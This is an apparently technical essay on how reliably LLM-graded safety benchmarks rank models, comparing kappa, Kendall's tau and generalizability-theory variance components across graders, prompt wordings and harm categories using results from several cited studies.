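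Some systems also changed rank despite the high tau. Traditional keyword-based systems mostly kept their places, while systems built on large language models, or trained to imitate them, often moved a lot. Systems that used GPT-4o to reorder keyword search results fell significantly under the new judgments. The best systems also could no longer be distinguished from people. Parry and colleagues scored the new annotators against the original judgments, as if the annotators were search systems. This gave a realistic ceiling of about 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the leading systems already scored 0.78 to 0.80. A tau of 0.897 is therefore weak evidence that the top few systems are in the right order, which is probably what matters most to anyone choosing between them.

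Another reason for caution in applying the result to safety evaluation is that search systems can return the same document, while language models each write their own responses. An assessor judges a document once for each query, and that judgment counts for every search system that returned it, so the assessor can't be lenient with a document because of the system that found it. A grader of language models, however, may react to a habit of one model, such as opening with a disclaimer before giving harmful help.

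### No kappa is high enough or low enough

Many researchers treat agreement between graders as a proxy for the quality of their verdicts. *Considering assessor agreement in IR evaluation* notes that this is common for crowdsourced relevance judgments, although no one had systematically checked that higher agreement means higher quality. Researchers often use a rule-of-thumb cutoff for kappa to decide whether a grader is acceptable, but studies that report both agreement and rankings give little support for any such cutoff.

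In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of cases from the European Court of Human Rights, three annotators scored legal reasoning that language models had produced in three settings. Their chance-corrected agreement was extremely low, between 0.09 and 0.14, but all three put the settings in the same order, as did three language-model graders. Three settings can be ordered in only six ways, so three annotators ranking at random would all agree about once in 36 tries, which makes coincidence unlikely but does not rule it out.

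For the Bengali safety benchmark in *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety*, Islam, Lia and colleagues (2026) gave 879 harmful prompts to each of 18 models. Claude Opus 4.7 labeled the 15,822 responses as refusals, discussions of law or policy, partial help or fully harmful help, and Gemini 3.1 Pro then labeled them all again. Kappa between the two graders was 0.63 with four labels and 0.79 with the labels merged into safe and unsafe. The two graders' rankings of the models had a Spearman's rho of 0.98.

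The correlation is high partly because the models were very different. Opus judged 3.9% of Llama-3.2-3B's responses unsafe and 89.5% of Mistral-Medium-3's, and no plausible disagreement between these two graders would reverse a gap of that size. A rho of 0.98 also allows many small differences in rank. If the 18 models were split into nine pairs of neighbors and the graders ordered every pair differently, rho would still be 0.98. The result is therefore good evidence for the broad order of the models but weak evidence for the order of any two neighbors.

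Islam and colleagues also compared five prompt styles and ran two safety classifiers on the same responses. Kappa with Opus was 0.67 for GPT-OSS-Safeguard and 0.01 for LlamaGuard 4. The table gives the share of responses each grader rated unsafe for each style, starting with the style Opus rated safest.

| Prompt style | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-OSS-Safeguard | LlamaGuard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual Bengali mixed with English | 45.8% | 53.3% | 20.1% |
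| Direct English | 50.4% | 54.0% | 18.9% |
| English, from an institutional researcher | 53.4% | 59.9% | 3.3% |
| Bengali, from an official or institution | 55.7% | 69.4% | 11.2% |
| Formal Bengali, in newspaper style | 63.3% | 74.4% | 22.4% |

GPT-OSS-Safeguard ranks the five styles in the same order as Opus, even though its rates are up to 14 points higher. LlamaGuard 4 orders only five of the ten pairs the same way as Opus, which gives a tau of zero.

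Islam and colleagues attribute LlamaGuard's low kappa to a stricter threshold for calling a response unsafe, but this does not seem to be the whole explanation. LlamaGuard's overall rate of 15.4% is close to the 14.7% of responses that Opus considered fully harmful. If only the threshold differed, LlamaGuard should also rank the prompt styles roughly as Opus does when only fully harmful responses count. However, the two agree on the order of only two of the ten pairs of styles. Opus found the institutional English prompts the most dangerous, with 20.8% of responses fully harmful, while LlamaGuard flagged only 3.3% of the responses to them, its lowest rate for any style. Graders with similar overall rates can therefore differ greatly on particular groups of responses.

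Kappas below 0.67 don't necessarily bring this kind of disorder. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) tested five models on 346 harmful questions, with and without documents to draw on. Some documents contained the harmful answer, some were only on the same topic, and others were unrelated. Three safety classifiers graded the 6,920 responses, with pairwise kappas of 0.47, 0.48 and 0.66. They still found the trends across models and conditions generally consistent across classifiers. They based this on a visual comparison of the rates, without a rank correlation, so it supports the main patterns better than it supports comparisons between similar rates.

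The same verdicts would give a very unstable ranking of the types of harm, even if they are good enough to rank models. Among the benchmark's 20 categories, financial crime had the fourth-highest rate of unsafe responses according to LlamaGuard-3, at 17.2%, and the second-lowest according to ShieldGemma, at 0.8%. ShieldGemma checks for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material, so it may not check for fraud. Since every model answered the same questions, such a gap in coverage largely cancels out when comparing models, unless one of them is unusually willing to help with financial crime, but it would still distort a comparison between financial crime and explosives.

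Fairly high agreement doesn't guarantee a stable ranking. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Shaik, Li and Luo, 2026) evaluated small language models, which often produce confused or irrelevant text. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B both graded the responses of 16 models on two benchmarks, labeling each response harmful, safe or ambiguous. Ambiguous responses include gibberish that is neither help nor a refusal. The weighted kappa in the table treats a disagreement between "harmful" and "ambiguous" as smaller than one between "harmful" and "safe".

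| | HarmBench | Simple Safety Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Same label from both graders | 75% | 81% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Ambiguous, according to GPT-4o | 55% | 6% |
| Ambiguous, according to Llama | 47% | 3% |
| Average range of a model's rank, GPT-4o's labels | 7.4 places | 0.8 places |
| Average range of a model's rank, Llama's labels | 4.5 places | 1.2 places |

The last two rows show the effect of changing how ambiguous responses are scored, not of swapping graders. Shaik and colleagues normally counted an ambiguous response as halfway between harmful and safe when averaging scores, but they also tried counting it as fully harmful, fully safe or something in between, and leaving it out. These choices changed the models' ranks even though the responses and labels stayed the same, so even perfect agreement between the graders would not have prevented the changes. Rankings were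 steadier on Simple Safety Tests, a set of 100 short and obviously dangerous requests, because it produced so few ambiguous responses.

Llama was a stricter grader than GPT-4o on HarmBench. It called 997 of the 6,400 responses harmful, while GPT-4o called only 432 harmful. In 263 cases, one grader chose "harmful" and the other "safe", and Llama chose "harmful" in 261 of them. These totals don't show whether Llama was equally strict with all 16 models, so the models' rank order could still differ between the two graders.

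### When low agreement is a warning

A low kappa can still signal real trouble. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested the popular idea that language-model graders may disagree with people on single items and still rank systems correctly. They used 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers to their request. This tests helpfulness, not safety, but it allows a direct comparison of kappa and tau on the same data. Five graders judged the same pairs of answers, and Han and Kim ranked nine systems from the verdicts.

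| Grader | Kappa with the votes | Tau with the voters' ranking | Pairs of systems in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 30 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 30 of 36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 21 of 36 |

Before collecting the verdicts, Han and Kim registered a prediction that the median tau would exceed 0.8. It was 0.67, so the popular idea failed their test. A common cutoff for kappa would also have done badly, rejecting all five graders, including the two that reproduced the voters' ranking almost perfectly. Kappa was low partly because each comparison had only one vote. One person's preference is a noisy standard, and that noise lowers every grader's kappa but mostly averages out in the ranking.

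Within this table, however, kappa and tau rise together. All five graders saw the same responses, so the mix of responses can't explain the differences in kappa. With only five graders, this is no more than suggestive, but comparing graders on one set of responses seems a reasonable use of kappa. Comparing kappas across benchmarks, or against a fixed cutoff, is much harder to justify.

Opus 5.5 has the same kappa, 0.20, as the weak grader in the worked example, where a larger sample was enough to recover the order. Han and Kim tested whether larger samples would also work for their graders. They used 23 pairs of systems for which the voters had a clear preference, with a win rate at least ten points from 50%. They drew repeated samples of up to 100 verdicts per pair and counted a grader as successful on a pair if at least 95% of the samples favored the same system as the voters. Haiku and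 Flash-Lite succeeded on 22 of the 23 pairs with only 25 verdicts per pair. Opus failed on eight pairs and Luna on 16, even with the largest samples available.

More verdicts didn't help because the disagreements were not spread evenly across the systems. Compared with the voters, Opus scored Anthropic's systems 10 points higher on average and Alibaba's 19 points lower. Luna, an OpenAI model that ran with its reasoning turned off, scored Anthropic's systems about 25 points higher. The voters aren't necessarily right, and Opus may have given accuracy more weight than they did. But if the goal is to predict the voters' ranking, consistently scoring one developer's systems higher than the voters do is an error that a larger sample won't remove.

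Han and Kim found this pattern only when they broke the verdicts down by each system's developer. Neither kappa nor tau could have revealed it. Han and Kim simulated graders that disagreed with the voters as often as the real graders did, but at random, and all five observed taus fell within the range that the simulated graders would produce.

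## Splitting the variance between systems and graders

One way to look for uneven grading is to sort the verdicts by developer, as Han and Kim did. Generalizability theory provides a more general method. It starts from a table with one row per system and one column per grader, where each cell holds the harmful-response rate the grader reported for that system. From this table, an evaluator can estimate how much of the graders' disagreement comes from differences in overall severity, which leave the order of the systems unchanged, and how much comes from strictness or leniency toward particular systems, which can change it.

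### The variance model

The design has to be *crossed*, which means that every grader scores the same responses from every system. The rate $X_{sg}$ that grader $g$ reports for system $s$ is then a sum of four parts:

$$X_{sg} = \mu + \nu_s + \nu_g + \nu_{sg}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the whole table, $\nu_s$ is how far system $s$ lies above or below that average, $\nu_g$ is the grader's severity, and $\nu_{sg}$ is the remainder. The remainder includes both the *system-by-grader interaction*, which is the part of a grader's leniency or strictness that differs from system to system, and chance variation in the verdicts. One score per cell is not enough to separate the two. Stanford AIMS Lab explains that this takes repeated trials in each cell.

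The part due to chance may be small. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), language models graded emotional-support conversations. Two runs of the same grader differed only about a fifteenth as much as graders from different model families did, although the differences between families include severity as well as interaction.

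When the same grader scores systems $s$ and $t$, the difference between the two rates is

$$X_{sg} - X_{tg} = (\nu_s - \nu_t) + (\nu_{sg} - \nu_{tg})$$

The severity $\nu_g$ cancels because it appears in both rates. If different graders had scored the two systems, their severities would not have canceled.

To estimate the variance of each part, the theory treats the systems and graders as random samples from larger populations. With $n_s$ systems and $n_g$ graders, one first calculates three mean squares:

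$$MS_s = \frac{n_g}{n_s-1}\sum_s(\bar X_{s\cdot}-\bar X)^2 \qquad MS_g = \frac{n_s}{n_g-1}\sum_g(\bar X_{\cdot g}-\bar X)^2$$

$$MS_{sg} = \frac{\sum_{s,g}(X_{sg}-\bar X_{s\cdot}-\bar X_{\cdot g}+\bar X)^2}{(n_s-1)(n_g-1)}$$

Mondal, Candel and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Intervals and Sample Size for the ICC in Two‐Way ANOVA Models*, list the expected values of these mean squares. On average, $MS_{sg}$ equals $\sigma^2_{sg}$, $MS_s$ equals $\sigma^2_{sg} + n_g\sigma^2_s$, and $MS_g$ equals $\sigma^2_{sg} + n_s\sigma^2_g$. Solving for the variances gives

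$$\hat\sigma^2_{sg} = MS_{sg} \qquad \hat\sigma^2_s = \frac{MS_s - MS_{sg}}{n_g} \qquad \hat\sigma^2_g = \frac{MS_g - MS_{sg}}{n_s}$$

Interaction and chance would make the systems' averages differ a little even if all the systems were equally safe, and the subtraction corrects for this.

The *generalizability coefficient* measures reliability for relative comparisons, and the *dependability coefficient* measures it for absolute rates. If the final score is an average over $n$ graders, they are

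$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_s}{\sigma^2_s + \sigma^2_{sg}/n} \qquad \Phi = \frac{\sigma^2_s}{\sigma^2_s + (\sigma^2_g + \sigma^2_{sg})/n}$$

Both coefficients are the share of variance that comes from real differences between systems, and they differ only in what counts as error. Severity appears in the second formula because a strict grader makes every reported rate too high. It does not appear in the first because subtracting one system's rate from another's cancels it. Medical researchers call these coefficients "ICC for consistency" and "ICC for agreement", where ICC stands for intraclass correlation. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) recommends calculating both, since a consistency coefficient well above the agreement coefficient indicates systematic differences between raters.

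These coefficients can give the opposite impression from kappa. In the invented example from the previous section, graders A and B had a kappa of only 0.21. B was 40 points stricter than A with both systems, so there is no interaction and the generalizability coefficient is 1. The dependability coefficient is about 0.002, because the systems differ by only 2 points while the graders differ by 40. Graders A and C had a kappa of 0.91 but put the two systems in opposite orders by equal margins. The estimated system variance is then negative, and negative estimates are usually set to zero, which makes both coefficients 0.

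### Twelve versions of a grading prompt

The HarmBench experiment by Zhang suits this method well because it is fully crossed. The twelve prompts are three wordings of each combination of structure (claim by claim or overall) and role (expert or neutral). The table gives the harmful-response rates in percent, with columns ordered from the highest average rate to the lowest.

| Prompt | DeepSeek V3 | GLM-5 | Sonnet 4-6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-4.1 | MiniMax M2 | Average |
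|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim by claim, expert, 1 | 15.3 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 2.6 | 6.6 |
| Claim by claim, expert, 2 | 13.3 | 8.3 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 0.5 | 5.7 |
| Claim by claim, expert, 3 | 33.3 | 21.1 | 18.7 | 12.1 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 15.8 |
| Claim by claim, neutral, 1 | 21.1 | 13.8 | 10.1 | 7.8 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 10.2 |
| Claim by claim, neutral, 2 | 17.8 | 11.9 | 8.3 | 8.9 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 8.9 |
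| Claim by claim, neutral, 3 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 19.4 | 14.6 | 5.2 | 2.1 | 17.2 |
| Overall, expert, 1 | 29.0 | 15.0 | 16.8 | 11.6 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 12.9 |
| Overall, expert, 2 | 23.0 | 12.9 | 13.1 | 7.0 | 3.9 | 0.3 | 10.0 |
| Overall, expert, 3 | 37.4 | 22.1 | 21.9 | 17.7 | 5.2 | 0.5 | 17.5 |
| Overall, neutral, 1 | 31.8 | 18.1 | 18.1 | 13.5 | 4.7 | 0.5 | 14.5 |
| Overall, neutral, 2 | 20.3 | 11.8 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 9.2 |
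| Overall, neutral, 3 | 37.5 | 23.0 | 21.8 | 17.5 | 5.2 | 0.5 | 17.6 |
| **Average** | 26.2 | 16.0 | 14.1 | 10.5 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 12.2 |

DeepSeek's rate moved by 24.2 percentage points (95% interval 20.4 to 28.7), while GPT-4.1's moved by only 2.1. Most of the variation comes from wording. With structure and role held fixed, changing the wording moved DeepSeek's rate by as much as 20.1 points. The third wording was the strictest in all four combinations of structure and role, with an average rate of 17.0%, against 11.0% for the first and 8.4% for the second. The reason is hard to see from the prompts. For the expert role, the first wording calls the grader a "senior AI safety evaluator" and the third a "seasoned content safety specialist".

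The prompt's effect also depends on the harm category. On copyright requests, which make up a quarter of HarmBench, the average rate varied by 39.6 points across the prompts. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points, so copyright must account for roughly nine or ten of the twelve points between the averages of the most lenient and the strictest prompt. Zhang suggests that people can reasonably disagree about whether, for example, a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful. An evaluation limited to cybercrime or to chemical and biological weapons would probably have been much less sensitive to the prompt, at least with this grader model.

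Pairs of prompts agreed moderately on single responses, with a mean kappa of 0.62. They agreed better on the ranking of the six models, with a mean tau of 0.89 (interval 0.80 to 0.96), so two prompts typically disagreed about only one of the fifteen pairs of models.

Zhang also looked for unstable pairs by resampling the 400 requests 1,000 times and counting the resamples in which the twelve prompts did not all order a pair the same way. This happened in 84% of resamples for GLM-5 and Sonnet, 68% for Kimi and Sonnet, 56% for GPT-4.1 and Kimi, and 52% for GPT-4.1 and MiniMax. These figures are high partly because a resample counts even if only one of the twelve prompts orders the pair differently. They also mix the effect of the prompt with luck in the choice of requests. Still, the 52% figure is a reason to doubt Zhang's description of MiniMax as stably the safest model, because it suggests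 GPT-4.1 is a close competitor.

A second experiment used the same twelve prompts but divided them among three grader models. Mean kappa fell to 0.47 and mean tau to 0.74. Zhang notes that this design partly confounds the grader model with the prompt. GLM-5 seemed to be the strictest grader, but it received all four prompts with the third wording, which were already the strictest when Sonnet used them. The last column below is calculated from Sonnet's rates in the first experiment and allows a fairer comparison.

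| Prompts | Grader in the second experiment | Its average rate | Sonnet's average rate with the same prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim by claim, wordings 1 and 2 | Sonnet 4-6 | 7.9% | 7.8% |
| Overall, wordings 1 and 2 | MiniMax M2 | 8.6% | 11.6% |
| All with wording 3 | GLM-5 | 14.2% | 17.0% |

With the same prompts, both GLM-5 and MiniMax were more lenient than Sonnet. The lower tau is more informative than the apparent strictness of GLM-5, because the two experiments used the same prompts and differed only in the grader model, which changed for eight of the twelve graders. After the change, two graders typically disagreed about two pairs of models instead of one. An estimate of the interaction from Sonnet's verdicts alone is therefore probably too low for an evaluator who might have chosen a different grader model.

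### Variance components and coefficients

The table of Sonnet's rates gives the following variance components, in squared percentage points.

| Source | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | Variance component | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | 5 | 938.9 | 77.1 | 72% |
| Prompts (severity) | 11 | 110.6 | 16.2 | 15% |
| Interaction and residual | 55 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 12% |

The system component, for example, is (938.9 − 13.3) / 12 = 77.1. For an evaluation with a single prompt, the two coefficients are

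$$E\rho^2 = \frac{77.1}{77.1 + 13.3} = 0.85 \qquad \Phi = \frac{77.1}{77.1 + 16.2 + 13.3} = 0.72$$

The next table shows how they change after averaging over three prompts or dropping the models with the highest and lowest rates. Approximate 95% intervals are in parentheses.

| Systems and coefficient | One prompt | Average of three prompts |
|---|---|---|
| All six, generalizability | 0.85 (0.67 to 0.97) | 0.95 |
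| All six, dependability | 0.72 (0.4 to 0.94) | 0.89 |
| Middle four, generalizability | 0.76 (0.46 to 0.98) | 0.91 |
| Middle four, dependability | 0.51 | 0.76 |

The intervals are wide because the system variance rests on only six models, or five degrees of freedom. If the effects are normally distributed, the interval for the generalizability coefficient follows from the ratio $F_0 = MS_s / MS_{sg}$, which is 70.8 here. The 97.5th percentile of the $F$ distribution with 5 and 55 degrees of freedom is about 2.81, so the lower limit for one prompt is

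$$\frac{70.8/2.81 - 1}{70.8/2.81 - 1 + 12} \approx 0.67$$

The 2.5th percentile gives the upper limit in the same way. Intervals for the dependability coefficient require an approximation, and Mondal and colleagues use simulation to compare several. All these intervals are rough for Zhang's data, since MiniMax's rates are close to zero and can't be normally distributed.

More prompts would not help much with this uncertainty, because the number of systems stays the same. *Ask Which, Not How Good* had 42 systems, and the interval for the system variance was still wider than the estimate itself. The paper therefore prefers the smallest difference that an evaluation can detect, a figure that does not depend on the system variance:

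$$MDD_{95} \approx 1.96\sqrt{2\,\sigma^2_{sg}/n}$$

The paper's full formula also has terms for the test items. With Zhang's interaction variance, the smallest detectable difference is about 10 percentage points with one prompt, 6 points with three prompts and 3 points with all twelve. GLM-5 and Sonnet differ by 1.9 points on average, so even twelve prompts aren't enough to rank them by this standard.

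The coefficient can fall even when graders disagree less, as it does for the middle four models. Removing DeepSeek and MiniMax reduces the interaction variance from 13.3 to 7.9, so the gaps between the remaining models vary less from prompt to prompt. But it also reduces the system variance from 77.1 to 25.2, which lowers the coefficient. An evaluator could raise the coefficient by adding one very dangerous model and one very safe one, without learning anything more about the order of the models in between.

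The same problem affects comparisons of the most advanced models, which tend to have similar scores. *Ask Which, Not How Good* graded its 42 systems on several sets of general questions, using up to nine graders. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of chat questions, differences between systems made up 4.5% of the total score variance, but only 2.8% among the ten most advanced models.

The coefficients also account only for variation across grading prompts. Sonnet graded the same responses each time, so if GLM-5 happened to give a few unusually bad answers, they raised its rate under all twelve prompts. The calculation treats such bad luck as a real difference between systems. With 400 requests, it adds an error of roughly one to two percentage points to each model's rate. This error is unimportant when comparing DeepSeek with MiniMax, but it is about as large as the gap between GLM-5 and Sonnet.

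### Interactions that stretch gaps and interactions that reverse them

The interaction variance is an average over all pairs of systems. Specifically, the variance of a pair's gap across graders, averaged over all pairs, is twice $MS_{sg}$. This average can hide one pair whose order is unstable among many that are stable. It also includes changes that widen or narrow a gap without reversing it. The following table separates these cases for six of the fifteen pairs in Zhang's data. Gaps are in percentage points, and a negative gap means the order reversed.

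| Pair, higher average rate first | Average gap | Smallest and largest gap | Standard deviation of gap | Prompts with usual order / tie / reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2 | 24.7 | 12.7 and 37.0 | 9.1 | 12 / 0 / 0 |
| DeepSeek V3 and GLM-5 | 10.2 | 5.0 and 15.3 | 3.6 | 12 / 0 / 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 and GPT-4.1 | 6.0 | 0.0 and 12.5 | 4.2 | 11 / 1 / 0 |
| Sonnet 4-6 and Kimi K2.5 | 3.7 | −0.6 and 6.6 | 2.1 | 11 / 0 / 1 |
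| GPT-4.1 and MiniMax M2 | 2.9 | 0.0 and 5.0 | 1.7 | 11 / 1 / 0 |
| GLM-5 and Sonnet 4-6 | 1.9 | −1.8 and 7.2 | 2.4 | 9 / 1 / 2 |

DeepSeek and MiniMax contribute more to the interaction variance than any other pair in the table, but they keep the same order under every prompt. The two pairs that reverse do so because their gaps are small, even though those gaps are among the steadiest. The nine pairs not shown also keep the same order under all twelve prompts, so only two of the fifteen pairs ever reverse, and eleven never tie or reverse.

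Most of the interaction in Zhang's data is of the harmless kind. A strict prompt adds many points to the rate of a model that often gives borderline help, but very few to the rate of a model that refuses nearly everything. A model with severity alone can't represent this. For the first prompt in the table of rates, it predicts a harmful-response rate of −4% for MiniMax. A better description lets each prompt stretch or shrink all the gaps in proportion:

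$$X_{sg} = \mu_g + b_g\,\nu_s + e_{sg}$$

Here $\mu_g$ is the prompt's average rate and $b_g$ is the slope from regressing the prompt's six rates on the models' average rates. The slopes run from 0.49 for the most lenient prompt to 1.50 for the strictest, so the gaps between models are about three times as wide under the strictest. Differences in slope account for about 85% of the interaction sum of squares. As long as every slope is positive, this part of the interaction can't reverse the order of any two models. If only the remaining 15% counted as error, the generalizability coefficient for one prompt would rise from 0.85 to about 0.97.

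Stretching changes the size of each difference, so "DeepSeek's rate is 25 points higher than MiniMax's" is still a poor claim to make from one prompt. But when most of the interaction is stretching, the smallest detectable difference understates how reliably one prompt can order the systems. DeepSeek and GLM-5 are only just far enough apart to count as distinguishable with one prompt, but their order is the same under all twelve.

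Counting reversals can also mislead, because chance errors in the rates can reverse a close pair even if the graders favor neither system. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) examines whether the safety order of models changes from one attack to another. Researchers have taken such changes as evidence that different models are vulnerable to different attacks, but a simulation with no interaction between models and attacks produced more of them than the real data contained. Bhatti and Vaddina recommend comparing the data with a simulated null model instead. In their analysis, the interaction on HarmBench was real, but 84% of a widely quoted interaction share on another dataset was sampling noise.

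A rough version of this check is possible for Zhang's reversals. Suppose there were no interaction and each prompt had its own sample of 400 responses per model. The 1.9-point gap between GLM-5 and Sonnet would then have a standard error of about 2.5 points, so chance would reverse the pair under about three of the twelve prompts. The actual number is two. For Sonnet and Kimi, chance would produce about one reversal, and there was one. Because all the prompts actually shared the same responses, chance should cause fewer reversals than these estimates, and a proper test would need the individual verdicts. Still, the reversals alone are weak evidence that the order of the models really depends on the prompt, and mainly show that these pairs are too close to rank.

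Close pairs are common near the top of a ranking. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, adjacent systems in the true top ten differed by about 0.01 points on a five-point scale. One grader would misorder such a pair 45% to 49% of the time, and three graders would do little better.

The sign counts and the coefficients are therefore best used together. For Zhang's data, they support the claim that DeepSeek has the highest harmful-response rate of the six and that GPT-4.1 and MiniMax have lower rates than GLM-5 and Sonnet. They do not establish the order of GLM-5 and Sonnet. Since Sonnet issued all the verdicts, the claim covers changes in the prompt but not in the grader model.

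### Choosing what to measure

Published studies often report that the choice of grader has a large effect on the results, but whether this matters for a ranking depends on the analysis. *CyclicJudge* (2026) tested whether graders differ in their average scores and found highly significant differences on two benchmarks. Four of five graders still ranked the models identically on MindEval, while the five graders put three different models first on MT-Bench. The test measures how severely graders score on average, so it could not have distinguished the stable ranking from the unstable one.

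Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, came closer to the right question. They wanted to help organizations compare models for which no labeled safety benchmark exists, such as models for Norwegian public services. In their tests, one language model, the auditor, held a conversation with the model under test, and another graded the transcript. They estimated how strongly each of the three affected the scores, using partial $\eta^2$, the variation due to one factor as a share of itself plus the unexplained variation. It was 0.52 for the tested model, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the grader. (These shares have different denominators and need not add up to 1.)

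The tested model mattered most, which is encouraging. Gautam and colleagues also argue that most of the graders' disagreement is about the general level of the scores and cancels in comparisons, whereas changing the auditor changes the comparison. But their statistical model only adds up the effects of the three factors, so any tendency of a grader to favor a particular model ends up in the unexplained variation. We therefore can't tell from the figure of 0.25 how much of the disagreement would cancel. They acknowledge that they did not separate the two kinds of disagreement.

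An analysis can also measure the average safety rate instead of individual systems. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) calculated how much each source contributes to the error in that estimate, using AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Four models responded to 36 requests, which gave 141 usable responses, and three language models graded them under several prompts.

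| Source of error in the average rate | Share |
|---|---|
| Choice of grader | 43.8% |
| Differences between items in the same hazard category | 20.8% |
| Item-by-grader interaction | 16.7% |
| Prompt-by-grader interaction | 12.4% |
| Wording of the grading prompt | under 0.5% |

Messing used these components to project how other designs would change the standard error of the average rate. Replacing one grader using one prompt with three graders using three prompts each would cut it by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three graders and eight repetitions would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. Spending the original budget on more graders and fewer items would cut the standard error by 9%.

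These results matter for estimating an average rate accurately, but they don't show whether the four models would keep their order under a different grader. Each item in the analysis is one model's response to one request, so the models are not a separate source of variance. If a grader were too strict with one model, the analysis would count that in the item-by-grader interaction, along with disagreements about individual responses that are unrelated to the model. Unlike excessive strictness toward one model, those disagreements tend to average out over many responses. Messing lists the lack of a system-by-grader interaction as a limitation.

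Suppose someone wanted to estimate the average harmful-response rate of the six models in Zhang's data with one prompt. The choice of prompt would contribute an error variance of 16.2 + 13.3/6 = 18.4, or a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points. The choice of 400 requests would contribute a variance of at most 2.7. The prompt would therefore account for almost nine tenths of the error variance, a larger share than all the grader-related sources together in Messing's analysis. Even so, thirteen of the fifteen pairs of models never change order. Prompt wording had only a tiny share in Messing's analysis, so such percentages cannot be assumed to carry over from one evaluation to another.

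An analysis of systems has to define what a system is. The 42 systems in *Ask Which, Not How Good* were fourteen models, each with three prompt configurations. On MT-Bench, 56% of the variance between systems came from differences between configurations of the same model. With one grader and an unlimited number of questions, the generalizability coefficient would reach 0.60 for ranking systems but only 0.40 for ranking models. Finding that one model with a particular system prompt is safer than another is therefore not necessarily evidence that the first model is safer in general.

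## Choosing graders, prompts and items

An evaluator can separate a grader's general severity from its leniency toward particular systems only if the grading is designed to do so. The first step is to generate each system's responses once and give the same responses to every grader. If each grader received fresh responses, their rates could differ because they disagreed or because one batch happened to contain more harmful answers.

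### Crossed and nested designs

The alternative to a crossed design is a *nested* one, in which each level of one facet appears with only one level of another. *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory* (Huebner, Skar and Huang, 2025) gives the example of essays that raters score on two occasions. If each occasion has its own raters, the raters are nested within occasions, and a drop in scores between occasions could mean worse essays or stricter raters. The table lists the arrangements most relevant to safety evaluation.

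| Design | Arrangement | What the verdicts can't separate |
|---|---|---|
| Fully crossed | Every grader scores every system's response to every request | With one verdict each, a grader's settled view of a response and chance |
| Graders nested within systems | Each system has its own grader | The system's safety and the grader's severity |
| Requests nested within graders | Each request goes to one grader, who scores all the systems' responses to it | The request's difficulty and the grader's reaction to that request |
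| Requests nested within systems | Each attack has its own set of requests | The attack's strength and the difficulty of its requests |

Evaluations should not use a different grader for each system, because a lenient grader makes a system look safer. Researchers may make this mistake without noticing when they compare a new attack's success rate with a published rate from a different grader.

Giving each request to a single grader is much less harmful if that grader scores all the systems' responses to it. The grader's severity and the request's difficulty then affect every system alike and cancel in comparisons. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, tested this arrangement on machine translation, using nearly 140,000 ratings by professional translators. They simulated many smaller studies from these ratings and counted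 how often a repeated study preserved the direction of every significant difference between systems. They strongly recommend having the same rater score all the systems' translations of a document, and also recommend giving raters equal workloads. For a fixed number of ratings, they prefer rating many documents once to rating half as many twice.

That last recommendation may not hold for other tasks. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) finds that the best balance between items and ratings depends on how the evaluator combines the ratings. Extra ratings help less when the evaluator only counts how many items each system wins.

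The translators' ratings also show that agreement on single items is a poor guide to agreement on a ranking. For English to Chinese, Kendall's tau between two raters' rankings of the systems averaged 0.29 on a single document but 0.85 over all the documents they both rated. For English to German, tau was higher on single documents (0.40) but lower overall (0.69).

Having every rater judge every conversation is expensive, so most datasets have only three to five raters per conversation. A large exception is *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), in which 123 people in the United States each rated the same 350 conversations with a chatbot. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 ratings per conversation. Their second set had 990 conversations and 173 raters, but each rater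 saw only part of it, so a rater who reported a lot of harm may be strict or may have received worse conversations. Neither set compares systems, so they can't show whether raters favor one system. But researchers can draw small panels from the 104 raters to see how much the results would have varied with panels of three or five.

### Prompt wording and repeated grading

A language-model grader's model and prompt are best treated as separate facets, since rewording the prompt alone can change the rates a lot, as it did in Zhang's HarmBench experiment. Giving every prompt to every grader model separates the two effects, which Zhang's second experiment could not fully do. It also shows whether a wording affects some graders more than others, as it did in Messing's analysis.

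The wordings should be interchangeable. Messing requires them to share the rubric, the answer format and the amount of reasoning, among other things. In a separate multiple-choice test, one of five wordings left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses ran out of space. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share of error due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%.

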